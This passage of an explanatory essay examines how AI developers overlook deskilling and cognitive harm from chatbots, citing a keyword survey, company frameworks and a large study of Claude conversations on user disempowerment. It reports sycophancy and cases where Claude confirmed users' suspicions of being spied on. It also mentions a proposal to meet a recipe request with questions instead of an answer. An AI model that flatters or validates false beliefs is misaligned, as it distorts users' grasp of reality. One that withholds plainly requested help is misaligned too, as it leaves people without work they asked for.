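The frameworks also mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, which suits weapons risks better than harm to users' skills. In the Turkish school trial, two chatbots ran on the same GPT-4 model, and pupils did worse on the exam after using one but not the other. Testing only the underlying model would not have revealed this difference.

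### Ten papers among 18,000

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched for keywords in two sets of documents from 2022 to 2025 to find out how much attention AI developers and researchers pay to these effects. The first set was technical reports, system cards (documents that describe a model and its test results) and similar material for seven model families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. The second was the papers from leading AI conferences.

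One study of company documents and conference papers found that the companies' concerns about cognition and mental health were "distinctly underplayed" compared with toxicity, weapons or factual errors. Of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety in some way, but only 10 dealt with cognitive and mental health. The study found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

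The method misses some relevant work. The published keywords for deskilling are "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation". None appears in the title of Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, and no topic on the list includes "critical thinking", "automation bias" or "calibration". The list has "over-reliance" but not "overreliance", the spelling many researchers use. Chalkidis and Søgaard used more specific terms for the conference papers and searched only titles and abstracts. They had checked the results for the company documents by hand, but there were too many papers to do the same.

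Anthropic's study of disempowerment, *Who's in Charge?*, described below, shows how this can happen. The machine-learning conference ICML published it too late for the count. The count would have missed it anyway, because its title and abstract contain none of the listed keywords for cognition, mental health, deskilling or addiction.

A bigger gap is that researchers publish most work on these effects elsewhere. Lee and colleagues presented their survey of critical thinking at a conference on human-computer interaction, and the Polish colonoscopy study appeared in a medical journal. The search therefore shows that the people who build language models rarely publish on deskilling at their own conferences, not that nobody studies it. Even if the search missed nine out of every ten relevant papers, the true number would still be only about 100 among 18,000, or 0.6%.

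### What companies do outside their frameworks

Some companies have written rules about dependence for their models. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but Claude should respond differently to someone who wants to improve. A rule like this describes how a model should behave, and a company would have to test users to find out whether it protects their skills.

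Companies also test models for related behaviour before release. Several check for sycophancy, and Anthropic reports that the rate of sycophancy has fallen from one generation of Claude to the next but has not reached zero. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Less sycophancy should help people calibrate their trust, but these tests assess the model's replies and don't measure how much people trust it. Emotional reliance is also different from depending on AI for a skill, since a student may have no emotional attachment to ChatGPT and still be unable to write an essay without it.

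Study modes, which ask students questions and give hints, address skill more directly. OpenAI introduced one in July 2025, and Google has Guided Learning, which its researchers tested in Sierra Leone. Students usually choose whether to turn these modes on, so the modes may mainly reach those who would have asked for hints anyway. In the Sierra Leone trial, however, pupils used Guided Learning in scheduled lessons with a teacher in the room.

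That trial and Anthropic's experiment with programmers both measured performance without AI, so companies can test for these effects. Other company research has looked at different outcomes. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a four-week study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which followed nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally, though loneliness may also lead people to spend more time with a chatbot. Chalkidis and Søgaard don't report any results on skill.

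### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of this kind comes from Anthropic and two outside research groups. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could disempower the user, which they define as leading the user to believe something false, make a value judgment that isn't really their own, or act against their own values.

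One AI model first screened out conversations where disempowerment was very unlikely, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of disempowerment and for four factors that make it more likely. A tool grouped and summarised the results so that no researcher had to read a user's conversation.

| What the AI rater found | Severe cases |
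|---|---|
| Could distort beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Could distort value judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
| Could distort actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| Warning sign: vulnerable user | 1 in 300 |
| Warning sign: emotional attachment | 1 in 1,200 |
| Warning sign: reliance and dependency | 1 in 2,500 |
| Warning sign: treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 3,900 |

Mild cases of the three kinds of disempowerment were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

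In some of the severe cases involving beliefs, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that people were spying on or plotting against them. In some conversations that could distort actions, users repeatedly asked Claude what to write in romantic messages and apparently sent the replies word for word. Some users later told Claude they regretted it. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm to beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to actions in 0.018%. They expect the true figures to be higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never come back to say so.

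These rates are approximate. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. But on a four-level scale, a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The screening step also removed about a tenth of the conversations that should have gone to the second model.

Sharma and colleagues did not set out to measure deskilling, and they don't count it as disempowerment by itself. In their view, losing a skill is disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on their values. Someone who has GPS, for example, can forget how to navigate by the stars and be no worse off. Losing the ability to think critically would clearly be disempowering, and losing the analyst's sense of whether a 12% fall in delays is plausible might be too.

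The method leaves out much of the work in which people might lose skills. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, and the screening removed those that were purely technical. The rating guide also treats help with technical tasks as posing no risk to the user's actions. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who had AI write all their code did badly on the quiz. If they had used Claude the same way at home, the study would probably have rated their conversations "none".

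### What a chat log can't show

Chat logs are still useful for studying how people use AI. They can show whether students ask for answers or explanations, and whether this changes during a school year. But they leave out most of what researchers need to know about a person's abilities:

| Question | Can a chat log answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the user ask for an answer or an explanation? | Yes |
| Did the user challenge the reply in the chat? | Yes |
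| Was the reply correct? | Sometimes |
| Did the user check it somewhere else? | Rarely |
| Could the user have done the task alone? | Rarely |
| Can the user do it now, without AI? | No |

Suppose the transport analyst asks for a draft, types "perfect" and closes the window. In the log, she appears to have accepted the draft without checking it. The AI company can't see whether she then signs it at once or spends an hour comparing it with the office's records.

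Even the measure of dependence relies on what users tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues' example of severe dependence is a user who writes "I can't get through my day without you." Someone who has slowly lost the ability to write a report may not know it, and has no reason to mention it to a chatbot.

The rates are also per conversation, because the study didn't link conversations by the same person. Suppose everyone has 500 conversations a year and 1 in 2,500 shows severe dependence. If these conversations were spread among users at random, the share of people with at least one in a year would be

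1 − (1 − 1/2,500)^500 ≈ 18%

If they all came from a few people who show dependence every time, the share would be 0.04%. The true share is probably much closer to this lower figure, since a person who depends on Claude one day is likely to do so the next, but the published rates aren't enough to confirm this.

Outside researchers could use the same data to answer different questions. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three external institutions design and run their own studies of how people use Claude. It acknowledged that the usage analyses AI companies publish often answer the company's questions rather than those of independent researchers.

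### Why is there a gap?

Chalkidis and Søgaard offer five explanations for why companies concentrate on other risks, though they say the list rests heavily on their own perception. Companies prioritize what the law requires and what makes customers comfortable. Some harms are easier to see in a model's output, and some are easier to make progress on. Academics also tend to follow the industry's interests.

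Some evidence suggests that commercial incentives matter. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others. The researchers also tested a preference model, a system that scores possible replies and is used to train chatbots, on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Picking the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering ones were. Training a chatbot to please people is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by itself. But Anthropic still published both this study and research finding that programmers learned less with AI. Commercial incentives may influence which changes companies make more than which effects they study.

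A better explanation for what the frameworks leave out is probably that the harm is slow and diffuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the harm must also be plausible, measurable, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Deskilling is plausible, and in colonoscopy it is measurable. But it is hardly novel, since Bainbridge described it in 1983. It is also slow, and the Norwegian results suggest that any loss may be reversible. OpenAI could therefore leave deskilling out without having decided that it is unimportant.

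A diffuse harm can still be severe in total. If the fall in detection in Poland was real and lasting, the rough estimate was one extra cancer a year for every 5,000 patients. Among 10 million patients, that would be

10,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 2,000

extra cancers a year, and no single clinic would notice. The estimate is very uncertain, but it shows why a rule that looks for sudden disasters could miss a large harm. Failure to acquire a skill could also be harder to reverse than deskilling, because a profession whose members never learned to work unaided would have nobody to teach the next generation.

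The lack of an agreed measure is a weaker excuse for leaving these effects out. Bengio and colleagues note that companies' risk frameworks typically set no explicit numerical thresholds, even for the dangers they do cover. Google's framework also includes manipulation and misalignment, which are hard to measure too.

Companies can fairly reply that a framework for catastrophes should stay short. If staff had to consider every way a chatbot might affect people, they could pay less attention to whether it helps someone build a weapon. Companies might also object that most adults who ask for an answer want one. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest instructing chatbots to protect users' cognitive abilities by asking questions, and they tried this on three examples. In one, a person who asked for a recipe got questions instead. Nobody tested this on users, so it's unclear whether it would exercise their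 critical thinking or send them to another chatbot.

Privacy is another difficulty. Finding out whether professionals are losing skills requires data on how well they work, and Oktar and colleagues warn that collecting it could reduce the privacy of both the professionals and their clients. Many people would reasonably object if an AI company kept records of how well they think.

Some researchers outside the companies also exclude these effects from the risks they cover. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a white paper led by researchers at Ashoka University and unrelated to OpenAI's model of the same name, proposes a database of AI safety risks for India. It explicitly excludes "cognitive atrophy", job losses and digital addiction, even though it calls them some of the most existential threats from AI.

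Aggarwal and colleagues count something as a safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. They exclude cognitive atrophy because, they argue, technical changes alone can't solve it. But in the Turkish trial, changing how the chatbot helped was enough to avoid the loss, so at least part of the problem seems to meet their definition, even if technical changes may not solve all of it. The exclusion is especially odd because education is one of the two areas that the database covers.
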